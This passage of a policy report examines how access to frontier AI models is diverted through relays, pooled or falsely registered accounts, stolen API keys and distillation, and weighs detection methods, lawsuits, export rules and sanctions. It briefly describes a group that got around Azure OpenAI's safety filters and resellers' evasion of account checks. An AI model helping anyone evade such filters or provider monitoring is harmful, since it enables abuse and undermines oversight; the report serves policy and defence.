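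The most revealing evidence on these checks comes from people paid to pass them. Qian had little evidence of this practice, but Cheng interviewed several people involved for *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*. One woman earned about $1 for opening a Claude account and buying a subscription with an email address and payment card that brokers had sent her. A student who recruited about 20 others said that each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah (about $3), split between her and the recruit. Some devices showed a face check, and the job ended if the check failed.

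The face check therefore stopped some registrations, but those who passed it were real people who were never going to use the accounts. At $3 each, opening 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories, would cost resellers $72,000 in wages, which an AI laboratory could easily afford. Repeating the face check when an account's use changes would probably help more than a stricter check at the start, because the reseller would have to find the same person again.

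Shell companies pose a similar problem for checks on businesses. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, relaying a South Korean newspaper report, describes resellers who register shell companies abroad, some of them in the United States, to sign up as business customers of Anthropic or AWS. These companies will pass a check that only confirms they exist, so the provider would have to find out who owns each company and what it needs the model for.

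A security key proves only that whoever is signing in holds a particular device. The website sends the key a random number, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device. The signature also covers the website's address, so a thief who lures an employee to a fake login page can't use the resulting signature on the real one. But a key does little to stop a thief from using session tokens copied after sign-in.

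The provider has to require the keys, and the licensee has to hand them out and collect them when staff leave. OpenAI's requirement is recent, and there is no good public evidence yet of how much diversion it has prevented.

### Tying a credential to a device or network

A provider can make a copied API key useless by also checking where requests come from or which machine sends them. OpenAI offers business customers both checks, according to Ansari. An IP allowlist accepts requests only from approved internet addresses, and mutual TLS requires the customer's machine to prove its identity with a certificate.

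These controls catch stolen keys and keys lent to outsiders. A valid key used from an unapproved address is one of the clearest warnings a provider can get, since it probably means that the key has leaked or a machine is badly configured. The licensee has to supply the list of approved addresses and keep it up to date.

Blocking known bad addresses works much less well. In April 2026, British and other security agencies, including CISA, warned that hackers linked to China route their traffic through networks of hijacked home routers and other devices. One such network infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The traffic usually emerges in the same region as its target, and the devices change so often that a fixed blocklist soon goes out of date. The agencies advise higher-risk organisations to accept only approved addresses and to require machine certificates.

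That advice is about company networks, but it also applies to relays, which can rent home internet connections in permitted countries. It works better for gated models than for ordinary ones, because a bank's security team works from a known network, while a student with a subscription may use several in a day.

### Usage limits and unusual patterns

Usage limits determine how much can leak through a diverted account, though they don't show that an account is diverted. When Ansari collected the figures in May 2026, Anthropic's entry-level API customers could send 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while Tier 4 customers could send 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. At those limits, sending a billion tokens would take an entry-level account about 23 days of continuous use and a Tier 4 account 100 minutes. A laboratory that can get only entry-level accounts therefore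 needs many of them, which gives the provider more chances to notice that they are related. Limits do much less to protect a gated model.

Providers also look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary customers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes signs from the September advisory, including heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that hit their maximum at once instead of building up, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies also say that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A quick switch like this is weaker evidence on its own, since keen programmers also try new models on the first day.

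These signs mainly help detect pooled subscriptions and distillation. A stolen key is often easier to spot because the provider can compare the account's current usage with its past usage. A firm that normally spends $500 a month and then spends $50,000 overnight has probably lost control of a key. But in the theft that Unit 42 described, charges reached nearly a million dollars before the victim stopped them, which suggests that any automatic detection was slow or that nobody acted on it.

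Low-volume diversion can escape these methods altogether, as the group that used Mythos Preview for two weeks apparently did.

Detectors can also flag large, honest customers, because heavy business workloads can produce some of the same signals as distillation (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A count of accounts caught, such as Anthropic's 24,000, doesn't show how many diverted accounts a detector missed or how many honest customers it flagged.

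### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are diverted. Its usage detector catches 95% of the diverted accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 950 diverted accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 flags are correct. The detector is quite accurate, but honest accounts outnumber diverted ones 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

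A separate check on the flagged accounts changes this a great deal. Suppose the provider examines payment details using a test that has the same error rates as the usage detector and errs independently of it.

| Rule for acting on an account | Diverted accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage detector flags it | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Usage detector and independent payment check both flag it | About 903 | About 100 | 90% |
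| Both flag it, but the payment check repeats 30% of the usage detector's false alarms | About 903 | About 3,000 | 23% |
| Either one flags it | About 998 | About 19,900 | 4.8% |

Requiring both flags loses fewer than 50 diverted accounts and removes 99% of the false alarms. The gain depends on the two checks being wrong about different accounts. Two measures of volume are too similar, because a company that runs large jobs overnight will look unusual on both. Payment details are better to combine with usage, though the two aren't fully independent, since a big company may have heavy use and pay for a whole department with one card.

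The result also depends on how common diversion is, which no provider can know exactly. If 10,000 of the million accounts were diverted, the usage detector alone would be correct for 49% of the accounts it flagged.

False positives are easier to manage for a gated model because it has fewer users. With 2,000 approved users, two of them diverted, the usage detector would flag about two diverted users and 20 honest ones. Only about 9% of those flags would be correct, but a security team can telephone 22 people. The team could also investigate anyone flagged by either check, which would add about 20 calls and make it less likely to miss a serious leak. A provider with a million accounts has to automate most of these decisions.

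### Linking related accounts

Providers can detect diverted accounts that look normal individually by comparing them with other accounts. They look for groups that share too many registration details, payment cards, network addresses or patterns in the timing of requests. This is the main tool against relays and distillation, and Anthropic used it to find the three laboratories' campaigns.

The September advisory accuses StepFun of using a pool of employee accounts and spreading sessions evenly across them. This hides any one account's share, but it can make the accounts' activity rise and fall together. Payment records become more useful when a relay strips identifying data from requests, because the provider collects those records separately from the requests.

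The Indonesian case shows how linking accounts could make up for a weak identity check. Different people registered the accounts, but brokers supplied the cards and email addresses. If the brokers reused cards or bought the addresses in batches, the provider could link the accounts even though their owners had all passed a face check.

Some links between accounts are innocent. Students at one university may share a network address, and a small company may pay for every employee's account with the founder's card. A link is therefore a reason to look more closely at both accounts, but weak grounds for closing either. The provider has to do this work itself, except where a cloud platform holds the payment data.

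### Test purchases from resellers

An investigator can also start from the seller by buying access from a relay, sending it a request that contains a distinctive phrase, and asking the provider to search its logs for that phrase. The account that sent the phrase is one the relay uses.

Marked requests produce very few false alarms, because an honest customer has no reason to send the investigator's request. A few hundred of them can also reveal most of a relay's accounts. If a relay spread requests at random over 200 accounts, 200 marked requests would reveal about 127 accounts on average, and 600 would reveal about 190. If the relay kept each customer on the same account, each purchase would reveal fewer accounts, so the investigator would have to pose as several customers.

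A match doesn't prove that the account's owner is guilty. If the relay uses stolen keys, the owner is a victim who needs a warning. The method fails if the provider hasn't kept the text of the request, although the request's time and size might still narrow the search. It also fails if the relay isn't forwarding requests to that provider, which tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest is sometimes the case.

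Test purchases have to be run by providers, or by investigators working with them, because outsiders can't search the logs. Providers may already do this quietly. The public evidence comes from outsiders such as Zhang and colleagues and Okta. Their work shows that it is easy to pose as a relay's customer, but not how many accounts a provider could find that way. Test purchases are least useful for gated models, because someone selling a single stolen login is unlikely to advertise to strangers.

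### Sharing indicators between providers

A relay that loses its Claude accounts can keep selling access to GPT, and most of the companies in the September advisory allegedly used models from more than one US provider. If OpenAI knew which payment cards, server addresses and registration patterns Anthropic had tied to a relay, it could look for the same ones. Some of this information is available without any provider's help, such as the addresses of the 80,000 relay servers that Markovic reports.

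The agencies want the US government, private companies and allied nations to share information, according to CyberScoop. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who would organise this or what legal protection participants would get. Both gaps matter because competing companies would be exchanging data about their customers. Cloud platforms and aggregators would also have to take part, since they may be the only ones who know who the final customer is.

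Providers have good reason to share information about suspicious customers, but there is little evidence so far that sharing works for model access. If OpenAI and Anthropic both flag a customer for heavy overnight use, their agreement adds much less than it seems to, because the two flags are not independent. Providers would do better to share the underlying evidence, such as a card number in a protected form, than just a list of suspects.

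### Altering answers without telling the customer

The agencies' most unusual recommendation is to alter answers for suspected distillers without telling them. A provider might make the answers less useful for training another model by shortening the model's reasoning, giving a different but still correct line of reasoning, or varying the style. The agencies argue that a distiller who learned of the change would switch to another account, and they say some of the companies already test for such changes. They recommend that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when their answers are altered.

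This has some appeal as a defense against distillation, because the operator learns from a ban exactly which accounts to replace. But the provider has to know who the researchers are, and a researcher running thousands of similar questions through a model can look much like a distiller.

Secrecy also makes the detector harder to correct. A wrongly banned customer can alert the provider to its mistake by complaining, but a customer who gets slightly worse answers has no way of knowing, as The Next Web objects. In the worked example, a provider that altered answers based on the usage detector alone would do so for 9,990 honest accounts and hear from very few of them. If providers adopt the recommendation, they should at least require two independent kinds of evidence before altering any answers.

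### What the provider, the distributor and the licensee can see

When a customer buys directly, the provider sees the account, the payment, the network address and the text of each request. If the customer goes through a relay, the provider sees the account the relay is using and the address of the relay's server. The text may hint at the customer's location, for example through comments in Chinese, but many Chinese speakers live in countries where Claude is sold.

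A legitimate distributor can hide almost as much. Anthropic can't examine a payment card that only AWS has on file, and how much else it sees depends on what AWS passes on. Software companies that build Claude into their products present a similar problem, because their users have no account with Anthropic. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) that, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy forbids such companies to misrepresent their product or its end users. The policy also covers customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, but Anthropic still has to detect any misrepresentation.

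| Information | Provider | Distributor, if there is one | Licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Yes for direct sales, otherwise what the distributor shares | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and answers | For as long as it may keep them | Depends on the service | Yes, if it keeps logs |
| Which employee sent a request | Only if staff sign in individually | Only if staff sign in individually | Yes, if staff have separate credentials |
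| Whether that employee still needs access | No | No | Yes |
| Who uses the licensee's own product | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, if users have accounts |

Time limits on stored data restrict the provider further. By Ansari's account, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can exclude their content from these logs or choose zero retention. Google's cloud has a standard retention period of 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models, including Mythos and Fable. If someone discovers a leak 45 days after it began, a 30-day log no longer covers the first two weeks.

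With zero retention, a provider can still screen requests as they arrive and see from billing records how much each account used. But it has no old prompts to search when it learns of a new warning sign or an investigator supplies a marked phrase.

Sometimes the customer holds the more complete record. Google's cloud can log full requests to other companies' models, but only on some endpoints, and it writes the logs to a database that the customer owns. An investigator who needs those logs has to ask the licensee.

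Only the licensee can judge whether a request made sense, because it knows such things as when an employee left, whether a penetration tester had a client that week, and who was on shift. The contractor whose credentials were used to access Mythos Preview might have noticed that the requests matched no assigned task if it had been comparing requests with assignments. Licensees are therefore best placed to detect the quiet leaks that matter most for gated models, but strict penalties can discourage them from keeping the logs they would need. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) notes that the measures in the September advisory are mainly for model providers, so the advisory doesn't help licensees much.

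### How ready the tools are

Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms for governing the use of finished models. It rates fifteen as currently deployable and two as near-term, meaning two to three years away. Two more need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but a mechanism with this rating may still fail against someone trying to defeat it.

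Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, a deployer (who serves the model or builds it into a product), an end user, and someone who retrains the model.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request tracing | Currently deployable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
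| Metering of tokens per request | Currently deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Licensing and access control per customer | Currently deployable | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Rate limits | Currently deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Proof from secure hardware of what was run | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Mathematical proof of which model answered | Requires research | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against an end user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against one with the resources of a state. Against a deployer with a state's resources, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate, largely because they rely on the deployer to keep honest records. For diversion, this suggests that providers can handle a student who shares a login, will struggle with a well-funded laboratory, and have little protection against a large distributor determined to hide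 its customers.

The ratings are one author's judgements based on documents, not test results. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms for readiness, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

Secure hardware and mathematical proofs, both still unfinished, would do little to help detect diversion, because they can establish which model produced an answer but not who asked for it. They would be more useful to a relay's customers, who could check whether they were getting the model they had paid for.

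## What can be done to those who divert access or buy it?

A provider that finds a diverted account can close it the same day without outside approval. All heavier sanctions, including claims for damages, asset freezes and prison sentences, take months or years and require a named target. Much of the debate in Washington in 2026 was about these sanctions, because closing accounts had not stopped the trade in diverted access.

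### What a provider can do alone

Suspension and termination rest on the contract, so the provider decides how much evidence is enough. They most hurt customers that have built work around their accounts. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. OpenAI knowingly serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms, and such a customer can't simply reappear under a new name the way a relay can, usually within hours.

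To recover damages, a provider has to identify the defendant, show that the defendant broke a contract, and prove a loss, all of which are difficult. Someone who buys through a relay has probably never accepted the provider's terms, so the contract claim is against whoever opened the account. To sue the buyer, the provider would need a different claim, such as that the buyer induced the account holder to break the contract.

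The provider's loss depends on how the relay got its tokens. If the relay paid full price, the only remaining loss is harm from distillation, which is very hard to value. If it pooled subscriptions, the provider could claim the difference between the subscription and the API price. Suppose a relay runs 500 subscriptions at $200 a month, each supporting usage that would cost $2,000 a month through the API. The claim would be $900,000 a month. The relay would reply that its customers came for a 90% discount and would never have paid full price, and a court might well agree.

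### Microsoft against Storm-2139

In the best-known lawsuit over diverted AI access, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It alleged that they had collected stolen API keys belonging to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. They had allegedly also built software that let others use the keys and get around the safety filters, and then sold this access. Some of the users made sexual images of celebrities and other people without their consent. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

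Microsoft sued under computer-misuse, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws. The court let it seize a website that the operation depended on. Microsoft said the seizure led members to speculate about which of them the company had identified, and that some wrote to its lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

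Those announcements reported a disrupted service and some names, but no arrests or recovered money. The lawsuit was still worth bringing, since a court order against a website works even when its owner lives somewhere a US judgment can't be enforced. But Microsoft had an unusually good case, with stolen keys, identifiable victims and ugly content. A provider would have a much weaker case against a relay that buys accounts and resells them.

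### What prosecutors have to prove

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. Using a stolen key easily falls under it, but breaching the provider's terms probably isn't enough by itself.

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because his login let him into that part of the database, whatever his purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone could put part of a system off limits. But since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people with exceeding authorised access merely because they broke the terms of a web service open to the public.

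Two earlier decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, show when a breach can become a crime. In one, a former employee used a colleague's login after his employer had revoked his own access. In the other, a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had blocked its addresses and told it to stop. The court found unauthorised access in both. A provider can therefore strengthen any later case by sending a relay operator a clear notice of termination, if it knows where to send it. Gated models are also easier to protect under these decisions, because an outsider has to get past a server that refuses anyone without approved credentials.

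Fraud law is often a better fit. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by lying about something that matters to the victim, carried out over electronic communications. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win painting work. The government got its painting done, but prosecutors didn't have to show that he meant to cause a financial loss. By that reasoning, a reseller who pays Anthropic's full price under a false identity could still commit fraud. The reseller's lawyers would argue that access to a model is a service and not property. Prosecutors could avoid some of that dispute by using another statute, which covers stolen or fraudulently obtained "access devices", a term broad enough to include account codes.

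A money-laundering charge depends on one of these other charges. The prosecution must show that the money came from a crime on a statutory list, which includes wire fraud and computer fraud, and that the defendant knew it came from some sort of crime. If the relay only broke a contract, its income isn't criminal proceeds.

| Conduct | Computer-misuse charge | Fraud charge |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a stolen key | Strong | Strong |
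| Opening an account under a false identity | Uncertain, better after the provider has banned the person | Fairly strong if access to a model counts as property |
| Lending one's own login to a friend | Weak for a public model, better for a gated one | Weak unless someone lied |
| Distilling through an account opened truthfully | Weak | Weak unless the customer lied about its purpose |

A laboratory that signs up in its own name and trains on the answers (the last row) has broken its contract but perhaps no law, which is why some in Congress have wanted a new offence. Ordinary relay customers are hard to prosecute because fraud requires intent, and some of them think they are buying from a legitimate discount shop.

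### Is using a model from abroad an export?

If model access were a controlled item, prosecutors could avoid most of these difficulties. They would have to show that someone wilfully supplied it without a licence, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison, and the provider's terms would hardly matter.

US export rules cover commodities, software and technology that go to another country or to a foreigner. When a programmer in Beijing sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia and only the answer goes to Beijing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the rules, has long advised that they don't cover selling computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the explanation that the seller is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the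 user". An answer might itself be an export if it contained controlled technical information, such as how to build a missile part, but help with debugging a website wouldn't be.

Commerce took the opposite view for two models in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. When it withdrew the directive, the department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Yet the same administration had declined to enforce an earlier control on exporting models, as former White House official Chris McGuire pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The directive is hard to reconcile with the general advice, but a company deciding whether an ordinary API customer needs a licence would still reasonably follow that advice.

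The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether Commerce has the power by adding "remote access" to the activities the department can regulate, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Commerce could then issue licences and impose penalties for such access. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate version had not become law by late November, and both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

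The Act wouldn't immediately make relays illegal. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of rented chips, and Commerce would first have to write a rule naming the models and users it wants to control. But BIS lobbied for the bill, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new power. This counts against the argument that BIS already had it.

In November BIS went ahead with its rule on rented chips. The rule covers indirect access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But it applies only above a threshold of computing power equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One programmer uses a tiny fraction of that, and even a busy relay may never reach it. The rule also doesn't apply inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, so it doesn't cover requests that a data centre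 there answers.

### Memoranda, bills and blacklists

The White House's main statement on the subject is NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent to federal agencies in April 2026. In it, he accuses mostly Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the administration promises to tell AI companies what it learns about such campaigns, help them coordinate, and work with them to develop good defensive practices. As for punishment, the administration commits only to exploring measures. The joint advisory that US security agencies issued in September provided some of the promised information.

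A week before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published an investigation that addressed penalties much more directly. The committee argued that companies would treat violations as "a tolerable cost of doing business" as long as the likely result was delay or a manageable fine, and it called for higher civil and criminal penalties. H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, is part of the same effort but is still only a bill.

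Two other bills might each help providers find diverted accounts, but they add no punishment for the people behind them. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026). In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal for federal guidance on resisting distillation.

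The government also has two kinds of blacklist. Commerce's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Treasury's financial sanctions can freeze a target's property and bar Americans from any dealings with the target.

The Entity List restricts items covered by the export rules, so if remote use of a model isn't an export, a listed laboratory can still lawfully buy it. The case of Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, shows how little the list does to restrict access to models. Commerce listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and in September 2026 the US agencies accused it of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The listing made it harder for Z.AI to buy chips, which if anything gave it more reason to copy other companies' models.

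Financial sanctions don't have this gap because they cover services. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that existing rules apply to API access, including access passed on by a distributor in a third country. If Treasury froze Moonshot AI's property, OpenAI could no longer serve Moonshot. Civil liability under these rules generally doesn't depend on intent, so OpenAI could face a penalty even if Moonshot had reached its models through a relay. Treasury tends to treat companies with good compliance programmes more leniently, but providers would still have to check every customer more strictly.

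On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories found to have built their models on "theft". The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026).

Three months later the government did impose sanctions over stolen AI technology, but the case did not involve model access. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents and founded a company in Shanghai. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned that company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that this was the law's second use and its first against Chinese organisations. The listing for one MiraclePlus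 fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks its property and bans nearly all transactions with it.

Ding received 12 months in prison after a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges, a decision the Justice Department is appealing, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Distillation would be harder to prosecute under the same law, since the answers a model gives to any paying customer may not count as trade secrets.

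| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Used constantly |
| Lawsuit by a provider | Used by Microsoft over stolen keys |
| Criminal charges | Microsoft said it was preparing referrals; the Google conviction was for copied documents |
| Export licence for using a model | Imposed on Anthropic in June and withdrawn the same month |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not law |
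| NSTM-4 | Current policy, with no penalties attached |
| H.R. 8283 | Proposed |
| Entity List | Used against Zhipu over military links; proposed for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax over distillation |
| Financial sanctions | Used over Google's secrets; threatened over distillation |

### The argument that the government has enough power already

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, published on the legal site Lawfare in November 2026, argues that resellers illegally sell China access to leading American models and that Washington already has the tools to pursue them (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026).

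Whether these sales are illegal depends on how the relay gets its access. Running a relay on stolen keys is illegal almost anywhere. Pooling honestly registered accounts may only breach a contract, at least under US law, although the accounts often turn out to involve false identities. Existing legal tools therefore cover a good part of the trade, but the government would have to show how each relay gets its accounts.

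Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) develops a similar position in more detail, mainly targeting the laboratories. It proposes three phases. First, Commerce would put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that they act against US security or foreign policy interests. Second, the president would declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act over the misappropriation of American AI. This would let him bar US cloud companies from renting the laboratories computing power for training, and freeze the assets of the executives, engineers and relay operators involved. Third, if the laboratories carried on, they would face full sanctions, which would automatically extend to companies they own by half or more.

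Phasing in the measures is meant to leave the laboratories something to lose. Each phase would come with conditions for lifting it, such as a commitment to dismantle the fraudulent accounts, which the government could verify. Fedasiuk agrees that the legal tools exist but wants them used against industrial-scale fraud, because every AI company uses distillation in some form and nobody could enforce a ban on it. His approach is sensible, and it is also easier to prove that someone used 20,000 false accounts than that a model got its abilities from Claude.

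This legal argument is mostly right. The president can freeze a relay operator's assets without action by Congress, but it is much less certain that doing so would reduce diversion.

### Foreign resellers and cheap replacements

A typical relay operator is an anonymous individual with no property in the United States, so freezing their American assets achieves nothing. An indictment does little more, because the United States has no extradition treaty with mainland China. Tremblay, writing in the William & Mary Law Review about hackers who work for the Chinese state, finds that computer-misuse and wire-fraud charges have had significant drawbacks as a deterrent. Relay operators are less protected than state hackers, and some travel, but a prosecutor would spend years on a business that one person could restart in an afternoon.

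The same problem exists on a much larger scale in another illicit market. In 2025, US authorities acted against Huione, a Cambodian financial group through which scammers moved money. Customers then moved to a rival marketplace, Xinbi, according to TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026). TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, estimates that Xinbi has processed more than $36 billion since around 2022. In September 2026 Treasury sanctioned Xinbi too, in an operation coordinated with the Justice Department (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*), and Telegram banned it. A relay with 900 users has very little to rebuild compared with a marketplace like Xinbi, which has a reputation and a large pool of customers to recover.

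The businesses that relays depend on are better targets than the relay operators themselves. The 304 relays in the cluster that Team Cymru studied ran on rented servers in the United States, where a court can order a hosting company to disconnect them. Stablecoin issuers can freeze the coins that some relays take as payment. Authorised resellers of cloud services have contracts and assets to protect, and so do the large Chinese companies that buy access. The House committee's report names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the relays' customers, and all three have much more to lose abroad than relay operators do.

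OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of those three companies, the Financial Times reported, and the Atlantic Council notes that export law allowed it. The government can hardly punish a company for secretly buying access through a relay when its subsidiary may buy the same access openly, unless the case is based on the deception.

China can also retaliate. A week after the October sanctions, its commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it restrict investment, trade and entry by foreign organisations accused of infringing Chinese trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing in China, so they have little to fear directly. According to Just Security, a bigger risk is restrictions on critical minerals, which would affect industries that have no part in the dispute.

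### Punishing the right party

The account that a provider catches often belongs to someone with a minor role in the scheme. Cheng interviewed Indonesian workers who opened Claude accounts for a dollar or two. Anthropic has their identities on file, so they are easy to find, but they barely matter to the trade. The brokers communicated with one worker only by text in a group chat, and she never learned who would use the account.

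The standard of proof depends on the sanction. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and a civil claim requires the allegation to be more likely true than not, while the Entity List requires only reasonable cause. The lower standard makes it easier to list a company, but it also raises the chance of listing the wrong one. The State Department says MiraclePlus provided seed money for a stake in Ding's start-up. MiraclePlus denies that it ever invested and says it had no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The two accounts contradict each other on a fact that should be easy to check, and tracing requests through several relays to a laboratory is considerably harder.

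Providers would have to supply the missing evidence. Anthropic says it traced some distillation to individual researchers through request metadata, which would give a prosecutor a good start. If a relay mixes a laboratory's requests with students' requests, the logs might show only that someone asked many questions about reasoning. The government might know more from intelligence sources, but it may not want to reveal them in court.

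### How far providers may act together

A relay banned by one provider can move its customers to another, so a ban would be more effective if providers imposed it jointly, but US antitrust law limits joint action. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to deal with particular customers. A customer that wins such a case collects three times its damages.

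AI companies can share facts with each other at fairly low antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. OpenAI could tell Anthropic about a suspicious payment card, as long as Anthropic decided for itself what to do. The risk grows if the two companies agree not to serve anyone on a shared list, and grows further if the list includes cheap resellers whose main offence is undercutting official prices. Exchanging prices or plans for new markets on the pretext of security would be riskier still.

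A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information goes further and exempts some information sharing from antitrust law. It plausibly covers information about stolen keys and the addresses of attacking servers, but less clearly covers information about a paying customer who lied about its country. Congress also let the law lapse in October 2025 and at first revived it for only a few months, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent system.

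The White House promises in NSTM-4 to help companies coordinate, but a memorandum can't exempt them from the Sherman Act. Providers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, or Congress could write an exemption limited to sharing evidence of fraud and stolen credentials. An exemption for joint blacklists would need more safeguards, because a small security firm wrongly shut out by two or three providers at once might have no comparable model left to use.

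## What do medicines, firearms and radioactive materials show about policing by licensees?

US drug distributors, gun dealers and suppliers of radioactive materials all need a government licence, and the government relies on them to turn away customers who shouldn't have the goods. They have had this job for more than fifty years, while the programmes for gated AI models date from 2026. Police, auditors and researchers have tested some of them, so there is evidence about what such businesses do when someone who shouldn't have the goods tries to buy them.

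### Controlled medicines and the duty to stop an order

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers drugs that people may abuse, including opioid painkillers such as oxycodone. Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle these drugs. They may supply them only to other registered businesses, until a pharmacist dispenses them to a patient with a prescription. Regulators call this a closed system. Manufacturers and distributors also report most of their opioid sales to the DEA.

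Distributors are well placed to notice diversion because there are few of them and each sees orders from thousands of pharmacies. A DEA regulation requires them to run a system that detects suspicious orders, meaning orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from the normal pattern. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that a distributor has two duties when it detects such an order. It must report the order to the DEA, which the court called a "relatively modest" requirement because the report involves only basic information. Investigators can combine that information with reports from the rest of the supply chain. The distributor must then either refuse to ship the order or investigate it, and may ship only if it determines that the drugs are unlikely to be diverted.

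Suppose a pharmacy that usually orders 5,000 tablets a month asks for 20,000. The distributor reports the order, holds it and calls the pharmacy. If the pharmacist has just taken on two nursing homes, the distributor can confirm this with the homes and ship the order. If the pharmacist says only that business is good, the distributor has to refuse. Reporting the order costs the distributor almost nothing, but if it refuses, it loses the sale and may lose the customer, since a pharmacy that finds another supplier may buy all its other medicines there.

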